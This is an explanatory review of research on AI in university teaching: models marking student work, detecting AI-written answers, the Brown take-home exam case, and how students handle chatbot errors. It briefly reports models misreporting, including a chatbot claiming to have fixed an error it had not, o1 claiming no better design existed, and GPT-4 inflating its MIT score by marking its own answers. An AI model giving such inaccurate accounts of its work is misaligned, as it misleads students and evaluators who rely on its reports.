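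Most of the models agreed much better with the most common mark among all 18, and a majority scored above 0.8. They may have noticed real faults that tired or kind teachers let pass, or they may have shared a mistaken idea of what the course required. Nobody re-marked the disputed answers, so the study can't settle this. Running the programs would have shown which ones worked, but the marker would still have to decide how much to deduct for a small fault. For example, a missing import reduced Claude's mark from 16 to zero at Tartu, but an answer with that fault could reasonably get any of the three marks on this scale.

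In a first-year engineering course in Australia, a model's marks had no detectable relationship with the tutors'. *Mark My Works Autograder for Programming Courses* (Qiu, Azimi and Lensky, 2026) compared the two on 79 submissions and found a correlation of −0.18, which could be due to chance. The model's marks averaged 60 out of 100, while the tutors' marks for the wider class averaged 81.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that the model and the tutors still recognised similar levels of quality, because their marks had similar distributions. But similar distributions don't show this, since randomly shuffling the tutors' marks among the students would leave the distribution unchanged.

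At least part of the problem may have been technical. In one example, the tutor praised the student's documentation and reuse of code, while the model's feedback was that the code and text were missing. If the software often failed to pass on the student's work, the study is weak evidence of how well the model can mark. Even then, a teacher using the system would have received a plausible-looking number for every student.

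### Teaching assistants and a model in a proof course

Mahinpei and colleagues also had OpenAI's o3-mini mark the 30 students' proofs. Two copies of the model marked each part separately, and a third chose between their answers.

| Who chose the same category for the solution | All five parts | Last part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Graduate and undergraduate assistants | 87% | 93% |
| Graduate assistants and the model | 67% | 33% |
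| Undergraduate assistants and the model | 63% | 33% |

The model and the assistants agreed least on the last part, which depended on the earlier ones. The model often found a real mistake but treated it as more serious than the assistants did. It also deducted marks for omitting steps that the course allowed students to skip, and sometimes for using a different approach from the lecturer's solution. A longer list of course rules might fix some of these faults of judgement.

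The model was more useful for writing comments. Another 13 assistants ranked comments without knowing who wrote them, and could choose to write their own. In the 81 cases where both human markers left a comment, the assistants ranked the model's comment first in 28, the graduate assistant's in 25 and the undergraduate's in 15. But they ranked the model's comment last in 23, more often than the graduate's. They liked its detailed explanations of serious errors and disliked its long comments on proofs that were already fine. When neither human marker left a comment, the assistants preferred to write their own in 60 of 112 cases.

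The assistants marked separately from the model and never used it to mark students' work, so the study doesn't show whether it would have saved them time or whether seeing its mark first would have changed theirs. The assistants often disagreed because one of them had missed an error, so a sensible way to use such a model would be to show markers the possible errors it has found, but not its mark.

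### Do models favour their own answers?

Students sometimes ask the model that wrote an answer to check it. This could fail because the model marks its own work too generously, or because it makes the same mistake again when checking.

When models mark proofs, there is little sign of a general preference for proofs written by models from the same company. After adjusting for the quality of each proof and the strictness of each marker, Gonzalez and colleagues found that models changed their scores for such proofs by between −0.014 and +0.033 on a 0-to-1 scale.

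Ma and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether models favour their own proofs when marking. Gemini 2.5 Pro overmarked its own proofs by 1.42 points out of 7, but its marks for o3's proofs were almost exactly right on average. DeepSeek-R1 overmarked its own proofs by 0.99 points, but it overmarked Gemini's by nearly as much. o3 slightly undermarked its own proofs.

Open-ended work may be different. The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own work, and reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that models preferred their own output to better human work. Open-ended tasks often have no reference solution to limit the effect of a marker's preferences. A model may also prefer its own writing without recognising it, because it favours the same qualities when it marks as when it writes.

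At UCL, GPT-4o marked its own answers to one electromagnetism question almost 89 points too high. Other early models also gave marks that were too high on the electromagnetism questions, so the main cause was probably that the models shared a weakness in physics. Asking a different model to check an answer helps only if that model is better at the problem.

### A perfect score at MIT

An early case shows what can happen when nobody checks a model's marking. In June 2023, Zhang, Florin and colleagues reported in *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* that GPT-4 got a perfect score on a test set of MIT coursework in mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science, excluding questions with images.

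Three MIT students, Raunak Chowdhuri, Neil Deshmukh and David Koplow, examined the data and code and published a reply called *No, GPT4 can't ace MIT*. They found that at least ten of the 288 test questions couldn't be answered from the information given, so a perfect score on them could only mean that something was wrong with the test or the marking.

The students found two main causes. Some prompts included worked examples that were nearly identical to the test question, so GPT-4 had effectively seen the answer. GPT-4 also marked its own answers against the official solutions. If it marked an answer wrong, the software tried another kind of prompt, and stopped once GPT-4 accepted an answer. This gave GPT-4 repeated attempts with feedback that students don't get in an exam.

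This procedure also gives a lenient marker several chances to make a mistake. Suppose a model always answers a question wrongly, and the marker accepts 38% of wrong answers, as GPT-5.2 Pro did with proofs. If the marker's mistakes are independent, the probability that it accepts at least one of five attempts is 1 − 0.62⁵, or about 91%. Its mistakes usually aren't independent, so the real figure would be lower, but the model's score would still be far too high.

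The authors soon withdrew the paper. They gave a different reason in their notice, saying they didn't have permission to release the data. Several co-authors also said the paper had been posted online without many of the authors' consent.

A teacher can test a model marker much as Questioner tests an autograder, by mixing in answers with known errors and counting how many the marker accepts. The errors should include false steps in well-written arguments as well as wrong final numbers, because the UCL and proof results suggest that a marker can do well on correct answers and still pass many flawed ones.

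## Can staff tell that a model wrote the answer, and what happens to marks?

Experienced markers can often recognise a model's work, but not reliably enough to accuse an individual student. In a blind test at Durham University, three physicists judged correctly 85% of the time whether a model had helped to make a set of plots. The models dated from 2023, and the better model's work was harder to recognise.

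A whole class's marks can reveal more than any single answer. At Brown University in spring 2026, students averaged 96 on a take-home exam and 48 on a supervised one. The gap is strong evidence that many had help with the take-home exam, but it doesn't show which students did.

### How mistakes gave models away

Early models sometimes made mistakes that students on the course would probably have avoided. One of the Durham assignments gives a possible example. Students had to find the zero of x − tanh(2x) near x = 0.96, using methods that improve a first guess step by step. With Newton-Raphson, which follows the slope of the curve, a first guess of 1 gives 0.958 after one step. But a first guess of 0.1 gives −0.006, and further steps settle on the function's other zero at x = 0, which is the wrong answer.

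The students had probably seen a graph of the function, which shows both zeros, but GPT-4 had only the text. It averaged 1.5 out of 5 on this task, perhaps because it chose bad first guesses. With clearer instructions it averaged 4.07, so a marker looking for this mistake would have found it much less often.

A shared mistake is better evidence of a common source than a shared right answer, because there are many ways to be wrong. When the model's answer is right, the marker can judge where it came from only by its method and style. In *Berkley Professor stops grading homework over AI*, Greenwood (2026) reports that Richard Borcherds, a mathematician at Berkeley, says obvious AI mistakes are becoming rarer and sees no easy way to tell a model's work from a person's.

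### The blind test at Durham

Yeadon, Peach and Testrow (2024), in *A comparison of human, GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 performance*, used a ten-week Python course for second- and third-year physics and natural sciences students. They collected 14 plots from each of 50 students and made another 50 sets with the help of models. All three researchers marked the 100 sets without knowing who made each one. They also rated the authorship of each set from 0 (definitely AI) to 3 (definitely human).

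| Who made the plots | Average mark | Average authorship rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students | 91–92% | 2.37 |
| GPT-4, clearer instructions | 81.1% | 1.17 |
| Half students, half GPT-4 | 76.0% | 1.30 |
| GPT-4, nearly original instructions | 71.9% | 0.47 |
| GPT-3.5, clearer instructions | 48.8% | 0.20 |
| GPT-3.5, nearly original instructions | 30.9% | 0.03 |

Among the sets that a model made alone, those with higher marks looked more human to the markers. But the half-and-half sets looked slightly more human than GPT-4's best work even though they scored lower, so the markers weren't just labelling weak work as AI. They noticed crooked layouts, odd font sizes and the plotting software's default colours, where students sometimes chose bold or garish ones. These signs are unrelated to physics, and a student could change the colours in seconds.

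The marks are out of date, and the comparison differed somewhat from a student pasting in an assignment because the researchers supplied the correct code for the earlier parts of each task and left out blank plots. Some of the students may also have used AI, although the course banned it.

The 85% accuracy rate is the average for three markers, who scored 77%, 89% and 90%. It comes from a test in which half the sets involved a model and the markers knew they were looking for AI. If only 20 students in a class of 200 used a model, and a marker judged 85% of users and 85% of non-users correctly, the marker would flag 17 users and 27 non-users, so most of the flagged students would be innocent.

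When markers rated plots "definitely AI", a student had made them 8.4% of the time. Plots may be easier to recognise than prose. Yeadon and colleagues cite an earlier study of physics essays in which markers did no better than chance.

### Code that the course hadn't taught

A model may also give itself away by using methods from outside the course. In AE 353, for example, ChatGPT's reports used jargon that appeared nowhere in the course materials. Lepp and Kaimre found something similar in the Java programs from Tartu. The course taught students to define an order for their objects and then sort them with `Collections.sort()`. All five chatbots used `Comparator.comparingInt` instead, which can sort laptops by memory in one line:

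```java
laptops.sort(Comparator.comparingInt(Laptop::getMemory));
```

The `::` specifies which method Java uses for the comparison, and the core course materials didn't cover it. Several chatbots also used other methods the course hadn't presented, such as `computeIfAbsent` and `removeIf`. In the first programming test, four of the five chatbots read files with tools other than the expected `Scanner` class.

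Using `comparingInt` is a reasonable clue that a model wrote the answer, because most students started the course with no experience of Java. But some had experience, and others could have found the method in a book or online. If just 5% of a class of 300 already knew the method, a teacher who treated its use as proof could accuse 15 honest students. Students may also learn it from a chatbot and later use it unaided. In a survey of the Tartu class, 87.8% of respondents had used an AI assistant for the course at least once.

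Ordinary-looking code doesn't show that the student wrote it, either. Gemini used `Scanner` as the course expected, and a student can tell any chatbot to use only the methods in the lecture notes.

Teachers also rely on vaguer signs. In *Editrail* (2026), one teacher said that AI-generated code is often "too beautiful and concise" for a student. A strong student can write concise code too, so it helps to ask for an explanation. In a course described in *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025), an answer passes only if a student could plausibly derive and explain it from the course material. A tutor can therefore question an unfamiliar method without proving where it came from.

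### How often does detection software accuse the wrong person?

Plagiarism checkers such as Moss can't determine whether a chatbot wrote an answer because, as Dickey notes, new code from a chatbot can look like the student's own. AI detectors are designed to recognise AI writing itself, but early ones wrongly flagged many human-written texts.

*From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) cites a test of 14 detectors in which all were less than 80% accurate and some wrongly flagged up to half of human work as AI-written. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes an older test of seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays. All seven flagged the same 18 essays, so a second detector that agrees with the first may be making the same mistake.

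Some newer detectors do much better on prose. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero and Pangram flagged very few essays from before ChatGPT's release as AI-written. But GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers accepted less confident verdicts and counted essays it labelled "mixed". A university that wants to catch students who used AI for only part of their work would have to use labels like these.

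A detector with a low error rate can still harm many students. If it wrongly flags 1% of honest work, and its errors are independent, a student who hands in eight assignments has a 7.7% chance of at least one false flag. In a class of 300 honest students, about 23 would be wrongly flagged at least once.

Results for prose may not apply to technical work. *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI* (2025) reviews tests on student programs and concludes that AI-code detectors are unreliable. In one of those tests, five detectors struggled to distinguish Python programs written by ChatGPT from those written by people.

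Better software can't prevent every false accusation over short technical answers. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) argues that any useful detector given only one finished text must wrongly flag some students whose writing resembles a model's. The equilibrium exercise is an extreme case, because a student and a model can write exactly the same answer.

### The take-home exam at Brown

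Roberto Serrano teaches an advanced course in mathematical economics at Brown. After a gunman killed two students on campus in December 2025, Serrano replaced the usual supervised midterm with a take-home one to make it less stressful. Students were not supposed to use books or notes. *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating* (Svrluga, 2026) reports that 86 students enrolled, about three times as many as usual. Serrano wonders whether the promise of take-home exams attracted them.

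| | Take-home midterm, March 2026 | Supervised final |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students who sat it | 86 | 59 |
| Average score | 96 | 48.6 |
| Averages in earlier years | 65 to 80 | At least 65 |
| Other results | 40 perfect scores | 19 fails, top score 95 |

*‘Humanity has chosen to become idiots’* (Gioino, 2026) gives the range as 65 to 80, while the Brown Daily Herald's *After AI cheating concerns, economics professors see in-person exams* (2026) gives it as 65 to 85. Either way, the class scored far above normal on an exam that Serrano had made harder than usual.

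One exam question had a short, direct proof, but Gioino reports that dozens of scripts contained a convoluted proof by contradiction, which assumes the result is false and shows that this is impossible. When Serrano and his teaching assistants put the exam into ChatGPT, it produced the same kind of argument.

Serrano then told the class that the final would be in person. TechSpot's *Professor's chart exposes the scale of AI cheating in college exams* reports that 27 students didn't sit it, of whom 18 had dropped the course and nine stayed away. Twenty-two of the 27 had perfect midterm scores. After the final, Serrano cancelled the midterm marks, made the final worth 80% of the grade and lowered the pass mark from 50% to 40%.

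### Could anything else explain the scores?

The 59 students who stayed averaged about 45 points lower on the final than on the midterm, so the departure of the other 27 can't explain the fall. Even if all 27 had perfect midterm scores, the 59 must have averaged at least 93 on the midterm for the class to average 96.

The exams were different, though. TechSpot reports that students had unlimited time for the midterm but three hours for the final. The final may have covered more material or been harder. Some students were still afraid to sit in a classroom after the shooting, which could have lowered their marks. Others may have studied less because they had expected a take-home final.

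The larger class may also have included weaker students. That would help explain why this final average was so much lower than in earlier years, but it would make the midterm average even more surprising, because a weaker class should not do better than earlier classes on a harder exam. Extra time could account for some of the improvement, but probably not for 40 perfect scores.

The shared proof is the best evidence that ChatGPT in particular was involved, since extra time alone wouldn't lead so many students to the same roundabout argument. If 5% of students would think of it themselves, about four scripts in a class of 86 would contain it, and dozens would be far too many for coincidence. But the teacher would still be wrong to treat every script with that proof as a model's work.

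The count of scripts may also overstate how many students used ChatGPT. The Brown Daily Herald reports that some students who often studied together handed in identical answers and lost marks on the same questions. One student could have asked ChatGPT and passed the answer to friends, who would still have broken the rules, but by copying.

The Decoder's *Grades dropped from 96 to 48 percent* describes a chart of 59 students' scores on the two exams. Nearly all the students' scores fell sharply, and three went from 100 to zero. TechSpot infers from the chart that probably only two students took both exams without AI. One scored about 95 on both, and the other went from 55 to 59.

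That inference goes too far, because an honest student could easily lose 20 or 30 points on a harder exam with less time. A student who used ChatGPT on the midterm could also have learned the material afterwards and done well on the final. Together, the scores and the shared proof are convincing evidence of widespread cheating, but they don't show who cheated or exactly how many students did. Brown's academic code committee asked Serrano for a separate complaint and exam script for each student. Most of his evidence was about the class as a whole, so individual cases would be much harder to prove.

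### Higher marks across a whole university

Chatbots may also have raised marks in ordinary courses. *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation* (Chirikov, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 grades from 319 courses at a large research university in Texas between 2018 and 2025. It used course outlines from before ChatGPT's release to work out how much writing and coding each course required, then compared how grades changed in courses with more and less of this work.

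As a simplified example, suppose the share of A grades rises from 43% to 58% in courses with a lot of writing and coding, and from 43% to 45% in the others. The estimated effect is the difference between the 15-point and 2-point rises, or 13 percentage points, provided that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

Chirikov's estimate was also 13 percentage points, an increase of about 30% on the 2022 level. The rise was larger where homework counted for more of the grade. If students had learned more, their marks should also have risen in courses that relied on supervised exams. Chirikov also looked at courses with more oral presentations, where a chatbot is less useful, and found no effect on grades.

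This is good evidence that chatbots raised marks for unsupervised work. It doesn't show how much of the increase came from cheating, because the study has no record of which students used AI. The university had no general rule on AI, so some students may have used it with their teachers' permission.

Some Brown economists have seen the same pattern on a smaller scale. Bobby Pakzad-Hurson told The Brown Daily Herald that students now do perfectly on homework and poorly on tests, and he now counts homework for less of the final grade.

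### How many students say they cheat?

In a survey of more than 95,000 students at 20 American public research universities, 37% reported using generative AI at least monthly and 9% reported cheating with it, according to Greenwood. Researchers from Berkeley, Cornell and the University of Technology Sydney published the survey in May 2026.

The 9% may not refer to all students. Greenwood's article suggests that it does, but a University of California article by Kapoor gives it as the minimum share among students who used AI. About two-thirds of students used AI, so if Kapoor is right, the figure for all students would be about 6%. Among students who used AI every day, 26% reported cheating with it, compared with 7% of monthly users. Heavy use may lead to cheating, or students who are willing to cheat may use AI more.

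The survey probably understates cheating on technical coursework today. The researchers surveyed students in spring 2024, when models were much worse at such work. They also asked whether students had submitted AI-generated content as their own while knowing that this might not be allowed. Chan and Brownell (2026), in *Why timing matters for research into students’ GenAI misuse*, point out that this wording leaves out closed questions. A student who used a chatbot for every calculation on a problem sheet could truthfully answer no. The wording may also be one reason science and engineering students reported less cheating than others.

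### Credit for completing homework

Borcherds has stopped marking homework for correctness and now gives credit for handing it in on time. His reason is that marking for correctness gives students "a huge incentive" to use AI and penalises those who are honest.

Suppose homework counts for 20% of the final grade. An honest student who gets 70% on it earns 14 points, and one who copies perfect answers from a chatbot earns 20. Giving both full credit for completion removes the six-point advantage, but it also removes the reward for correct answers, and the homework mark no longer indicates who understands the material.

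Borcherds calls this "not a very good system" but doesn't have a better one. It may not stop students from using AI, since a chatbot is the quickest way to complete the homework. Sylvia Kuo, another economist at Brown, marks homework on effort and still sees answers that look AI-generated. Serrano has gone further and will give weekly homework no weight. His students will have nothing to gain by cheating on it, but they may skip it.

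### The costs of supervised exams

Other teachers are moving more of the marks to supervised exams. Princeton had trusted students to sit exams unsupervised for 133 years, but in May 2026 its staff voted to require supervisors in every exam room. Most of the professors interviewed in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *What's Foul and Fair When Students Use AI?* had recently replaced take-home work with in-person assessments.

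Supervision makes cheating harder but does not rule it out. Svrluga describes calculators with cameras and built-in AI, and glasses that can show the wearer answers, so supervisors have to check what students bring into the room.

Even an exam with no cheating can measure only what students can do in a few hours. Chirikov, who led the survey, told Kapoor that universities teach a much broader set of skills, some of which need prolonged work. Serrano used to value take-home exams because he could set harder questions.

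Dropping projects to prevent cheating would be a serious loss for engineering, because departments would stop testing the work on which the AE 353 students had the clearest advantage over ChatGPT.

### Asking students to explain their work

Oral exams let instructors keep assigning projects and check whether students understand what they handed in. Phil Gressman, a mathematician at the University of Pennsylvania, replaced a written final with individual oral exams in 2020. He told the university that follow-up questions gave him a better sense of what students understood.

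The main drawback is time. At 15 minutes per student, a class of 300 would need 75 hours of conversation for a single assignment, not counting preparation or marking. Some students will also be too nervous to clearly explain material they know well.

Software could save staff time. *Explain Your Code* (2026) describes a system that uses AI to question students about their own programs. It gives separate scores for how well they understand the code and how likely they are to have written it. A student who defends a bad design choice can still be rated a likely author if they mention details that only someone who had worked on the program would know. Staff see the authorship rating, but it doesn't affect the grade.

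In one case, the system found strong signs that AI had written a student's code, including the same pattern in four files and no trace of how the program had developed. But the student could explain why a program can read its standard input only once, and went through a chain of six commands step by step. The student may have written the code, or studied a chatbot's version until it made sense. If the marks were for understanding the program, the student had earned them either way. But the explanation wasn't enough to show that the student had met a requirement to write the program alone.

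## Can students tell when an answer is wrong, and does it affect their learning?

Students often miss a model's mistakes, even when they know there may be some. *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (Stevens News, 2025) describes an experiment in which learners had about a 15% chance of reporting an error that researchers planted in a statistics chatbot's answers. Correct answers can hold back learning too, mainly when students use them instead of doing the work.

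### Why checking an answer can be as hard as finding it

Some parts of an answer are easy to check. In the equilibrium exercise, a student can confirm x = 1 by putting it into the equation and getting zero. But to notice that −1 is missing, the student needs the algebra the exercise is supposed to teach.

Programming students can run their code, but a failed test may not tell them what is wrong. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* describes a task designed so that GPT-3.5 would get it wrong. After several failed attempts, the chatbot told one student that the faulty code in the exercise had no faults, and the student ended the session. Another student couldn't understand an error message, and the chatbot claimed to have fixed the error.

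Students also get little practice at finding errors, because most answers are right. In *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants*, Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2025) sampled 200 conversations from each computer science course that used their GPT-4 assistant and judged most of its responses correct and helpful. If 7% of answers are wrong, a student who checks every answer will find an error in about one in 14, and may well stop checking.

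### Three errors in a power circuit

In *VArsity*, Talkington and Molzahn (2025) describe giving students a ChatGPT solution as part of the exams in their power systems course at Georgia Tech and asking them to find, explain and correct its errors. Most students in the course are final-year undergraduates or first-year graduate students.

The spring 2025 problem was about reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current circuit without doing useful work. The equipment always uses 50 watts of useful power, but its reactive power varies between −36 and 60 units. The designer can add an inductor, which raises the total reactive power by a fixed amount, and a capacitor with a switch, which lowers it by a fixed amount. The goal is to keep the worst power factor, P/√(P² + Q²), as close to 1 as possible, where P is the useful power and Q is the reactive power the source must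 handle.

OpenAI's o1 chose components that made Q zero at the two ends of the range. This sounds sensible, but it leaves a lot of reactive power in the middle. The best design moves the two zero points inwards:

| Reactive power of the equipment | Left over in o1's design | Left over in the best design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −36 | 0 | 24 |
| −12 | 24 | 0 |
| 12 | 48 | 24 |
| 36 | 24 | 0 |
| 60 | 0 | 24 |

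The worst power factor in o1's design is 50/√(50² + 48²), or about 0.72, compared with about 0.90 in the best design. o1 also misstated how much reactive power its design would leave and wrongly claimed that no better design was possible.

Of the 30 students, 11 found all three errors, five found two, seven found one and seven found none. Only eight then gave a full correction. The students knew they were looking for errors, so students who use ChatGPT for ordinary homework would probably notice fewer.

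The class of autumn 2023 had done much better with GPT-4's answer to a similar problem. That answer had nearly a dozen significant errors, and 21 of 28 students found all or almost all of them. Many were basic calculation errors. For example, GPT-4 gave a reactance of 4,167 ohms where its own formula gives about 4.2. A student can catch that with a calculator, without knowing what the best design is. Still, 18 of the 28 students didn't manage to correct the whole solution.

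The two years had different students and different problems, so the newer model may not explain all of the difference. But o1's main error was clearly subtler than GPT-4's. OpenAI's o3, released soon afterwards, got both power factor problems essentially right, though it still had trouble writing the equations for power flow in a small network. As models improve, students will probably encounter fewer errors, but may find the remaining ones harder to notice.

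### When the student makes the same mistake

One Georgia Tech student solved the problem before looking at ChatGPT's solution, as a precaution. The student got the same wrong answer as ChatGPT and then didn't know what to do.

Comparing answers works well only if the student and the model tend to make different mistakes. Suppose each has a 70% chance of solving a problem, independently of the other. Both will be right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. If there are many possible wrong answers, two matching answers are almost certainly right. But if everyone who goes wrong makes the same mistake, about one in six matching answers will be wrong.

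Talkington and Molzahn think that recent models' logical errors often resemble students' errors. They wrote the power factor problem themselves, so o1 can't have copied a student's wrong solution to it from its training text.

There is some evidence for this. *Are LLM-based Chatbots Good Enough to Support Computer Science Students* (Stamatakis, Gavali and colleagues, 2026) compared models' and students' mistakes on 70 multiple-choice questions about data visualisation. GPT-5.2's wrong choices matched the students' most common wrong choices about 56% of the time, compared with 24% for Mistral-7B, a much smaller model. Some matches would happen by chance, because each question had only four options. GPT-5.2 also made fewer mistakes, perhaps mainly on questions with an especially tempting wrong option.

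### Obvious errors and plausible ones

Students may also get wrong explanations from software that their own teachers provide. *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) examines a mock exam in introductory statistics at LMU Munich in January 2024. Seventy students did up to 38 exercises, and GPT-4 commented on each answer. It had the lecturers' solutions, so it didn't need to solve the exercises itself.

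One of the researchers read all 2,389 comments and flagged any that could mislead a first-term student. A second researcher checked the flagged ones. They found at least one error in 167 comments:

| Student's answer | Comments | Comments with an error | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 1,151 | 30 | 2.6% |
| Wrong | 1,238 | 137 | 11.1% |
| All | 2,389 | 167 | 7.0% |

The average student therefore got 34 comments, two or three of which contained an error. Comments on wrong answers were about four times as likely to contain an error, although these are the comments students most need.

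Herklotz and colleagues separate errors that students can easily notice from convincing but false explanations. In ten comments, for example, GPT-4 rejected the correct answer of 0.3021 euros and gave 30 cents as the right answer. In another exercise, about people who owned dogs or cats, it mentioned birds and fish. Most students would recognise both mistakes, though the first might worry someone who was already unsure.

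A more plausible error appeared in 30 comments on a regression exercise. Regression estimates how one quantity changes with another. One variable in the exercise was 1 for households with children and 0 for those without, but GPT-4 treated it as the number of children. Suppose the estimated effect on holiday spending is −200 euros. This means that households with children spend 200 euros less than those without. Under GPT-4's interpretation, each child reduces spending by 200 euros, so a family with three children would spend 600 euros less. Both interpretations sound reasonable, and a student can tell which is right only by checking how the variable was defined.

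In eight other comments, GPT-4 confused ordinal variables, whose values have an order (such as school grades), with nominal ones, whose values don't (such as eye colours). A student who is just learning this distinction has no reason to doubt the explanation.

The researchers didn't test whether students noticed the errors or learned anything false from them. In a survey, 93% of respondents rated the comments useful. That rating is fair because the comments were usually right, but it doesn't show that respondents noticed the errors.

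Two exercises accounted for 64 of the 167 faulty comments because GPT-4 repeated the same mistake for one student after another. A lecturer would probably have found both problems by reading a few comments on each exercise before the exam.

### What happens when researchers plant errors

The experiment with the statistics chatbot did measure the effect on students. For *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) recruited 177 people, including college students and adult learners. They programmed the chatbot to make a specific factual error about the topic each learner was studying. Learners could check its answers in an online textbook or with a search engine, and they earned a small bonus for reporting problems.

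According to Stevens News, learners who encountered chatbot errors averaged between 25% and 30% on practice problems, compared with between 60% and 66% for those with an error-free chatbot. Li and colleagues also found that undetected errors reduced learners' confidence in their own abilities.

The researchers describe the experiment as quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but a gap of at least 30 percentage points is hard to explain without the errors. The 15% reporting rate is a less certain measure of what learners noticed, because some may have doubted an answer without pressing the button to report it. Because the researchers chose where to put the errors, the results show how much harm an error can do, but not how often students encounter one.

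In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), some learners checked the chatbot only when it contradicted what they already knew. This strategy fails for beginners, who may know nothing about the topic or have the wrong idea. Other learners assumed the chatbot knew better. Those who trusted it less reported its errors more often. Li, Song and colleagues also blame missed errors on mental overload and the temptation to put quick progress ahead of learning.

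Non-native English speakers and people with little experience of chatbots reported fewer of the errors. Accuracy fell most among women and among learners who knew less about statistics beforehand.

Tiffany Li, who led the research, suggests that teachers might save chatbots for later in a course, when students know the basics. This would protect beginners, but it would withhold help from the students who seem to want it most. Liu and colleagues found that students used their assistant more in introductory courses than in advanced ones.

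### Marking the model's answer instead of solving the problem

If checking a solution takes a lot of understanding, it might also be a good way to learn. Dickey, Mertzanidis and Psomas (2026), in *Is Solving Better Than Evaluating GenAI Solutions?*, tested this idea with 220 students in a third-year algorithms course at Purdue University in spring 2025.

Each of the six homework assignments had three ordinary exercises and a harder fourth one, worth 10 of the 100 points. For the fourth exercise, the researchers tested problems in several separate GPT-4o chats and chose ones that the model consistently failed to solve fully. They randomly assigned students' study groups to Group A or Group B. For the first three assignments, Group A gave the hard problem to ChatGPT and evaluated its solution, while Group B solved the problem. The groups swapped tasks for the last three, so every student did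 both kinds of work (a crossover design).

In one problem, students had to find the longest roller coaster they could build from a set of spare parts. Each part is a string of signs, with a plus for each foot it climbs and a minus for each foot it drops. The ride must start and end on the ground and never go below it.

Suppose the parts are `--+++`, `++` and `---`. The first part can't start the ride, because it would go straight underground. The course's solution begins by sorting the parts by the lowest point that each reaches on its own, which gives the order `++`, `--+++`, `---`. It then fills in a two-dimensional table of the longest track that ends at each height:

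| Parts considered so far | Ends on the ground | Ends at 2 feet | Ends at 3 feet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `++` | 0 | 2 | None |
| `++` and `--+++` | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| All three | 10 | 2 | 7 |

The longest finished ride uses all three parts and has length 10.

GPT-4o didn't sort the parts, and it often used a one-dimensional table. Such a table loses essential information if it keeps only the longest track after each part. Suppose the last part is `--` instead of `---`. The longest track before it has length 7 and ends at 3 feet, so adding `--` leaves the ride one foot above the ground. The best finished ride is `++--`, but the program can't find it because it has discarded the shorter track that ends at 2 feet. A student who can explain this error has understood the main idea of the solution.

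The students who evaluated ChatGPT's work had to say whether any error was minor or major and explain why. They didn't have to fix it. Their average scores out of 10 were mostly higher than those of the students who solved the same problems:

| Topic | Evaluating | Solving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Induction | 5.41 | 6.23 |
| Divide and conquer | 6.38 | 5.95 |
| Dynamic programming (the roller coaster) | 6.11 | 5.36 |
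| **Average, first half** | **5.97** | **5.85** |
| Graph problems | 6.41 | 2.99 |
| Network flow | 7.21 | 3.90 |
| Reductions | 6.54 | 5.55 |
| **Average, second half** | **6.72** | **4.15** |

These scores don't show that evaluating taught students more, because the two tasks had different mark schemes. Solvers needed a correct algorithm, a proof and a running-time analysis, while evaluators got credit for an accurate diagnosis. It may be easier to earn six points by explaining what is wrong with a solution than by writing a correct one.

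### Why similar exam results don't prove the methods equal

The supervised exams give a fairer comparison, since everyone answered the same questions:

| Exam | Average for students who had just been evaluating | Average for students who had just been solving | 95% confidence interval for the difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Midterm, out of 101 | 60.7 | 61.8 | −4.8 to +2.6 |
| Final, out of 113 | 59.1 | 58.2 | −3.6 to +5.4 |

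Neither difference is statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced either one. But the confidence intervals are also consistent with evaluation having lowered midterm scores by almost five points and raised final scores by more than five.

To show that two methods are about equally good, researchers have to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then check that the whole interval falls within that limit. Neither exam's results rule out a difference of three points, which a teacher might care about. Dickey and colleagues make the same point and don't claim that the methods are equal.

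The experiment also had limited power to show an effect on the exams. Only one exercise in each assignment differed between the groups, so even a large benefit from that exercise might barely change an exam mark. By the final exam, every student had spent half the course on each task. Because students worked in groups, their results weren't fully independent, so the intervals understate the uncertainty.

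Each exam included one question that needed the same idea as an earlier homework problem, so any effect should have been easier to see there. On the final, evaluators averaged 5.43 out of 15 and solvers 5.79, again not a significant difference. At least half of each group got zero on the midterm question, so it could hardly have shown a difference between the groups.

Most students said the new assignments hadn't changed how they studied. Dickey and colleagues suggest making the evaluation more demanding, for example by asking students to find the first wrong step, construct a case where the algorithm fails and then repair it. They haven't yet tested this version.

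### Seeing a model's answers during a test

Stamatakis and colleagues looked at a more immediate effect, whether students change their answers after seeing a model's answers. Master's students took the same multiple-choice test twice. One group never saw GPT-4o's answers and explanations, one saw them only the first time, and one saw them only the second time. The researchers ran the study in two courses and deliberately included questions that GPT-4o got wrong.

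| | Visual data analysis | Computer vision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o's own score | 90.0% | 84.4% |
| Students before seeing its answers | 80.9% | 94.8% |
| The same students with its answers | 85.5% | 93.8% |
| Students who never saw them, first attempt | 79.3% | 91.4% |
| Students who never saw them, second attempt | 80.7% | 91.8% |

In both courses, the students' scores moved towards GPT-4o's, rising where it scored higher than they did and falling slightly where it scored lower. We would expect this if students sometimes accept a suggestion without being able to judge it.

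However, the groups had only 9 to 16 students each, and the main statistical test found no significant effect in either course. Students also had the suggestions in front of them when they answered, so the study didn't directly measure what they learned.

### Can a correct answer reduce learning?

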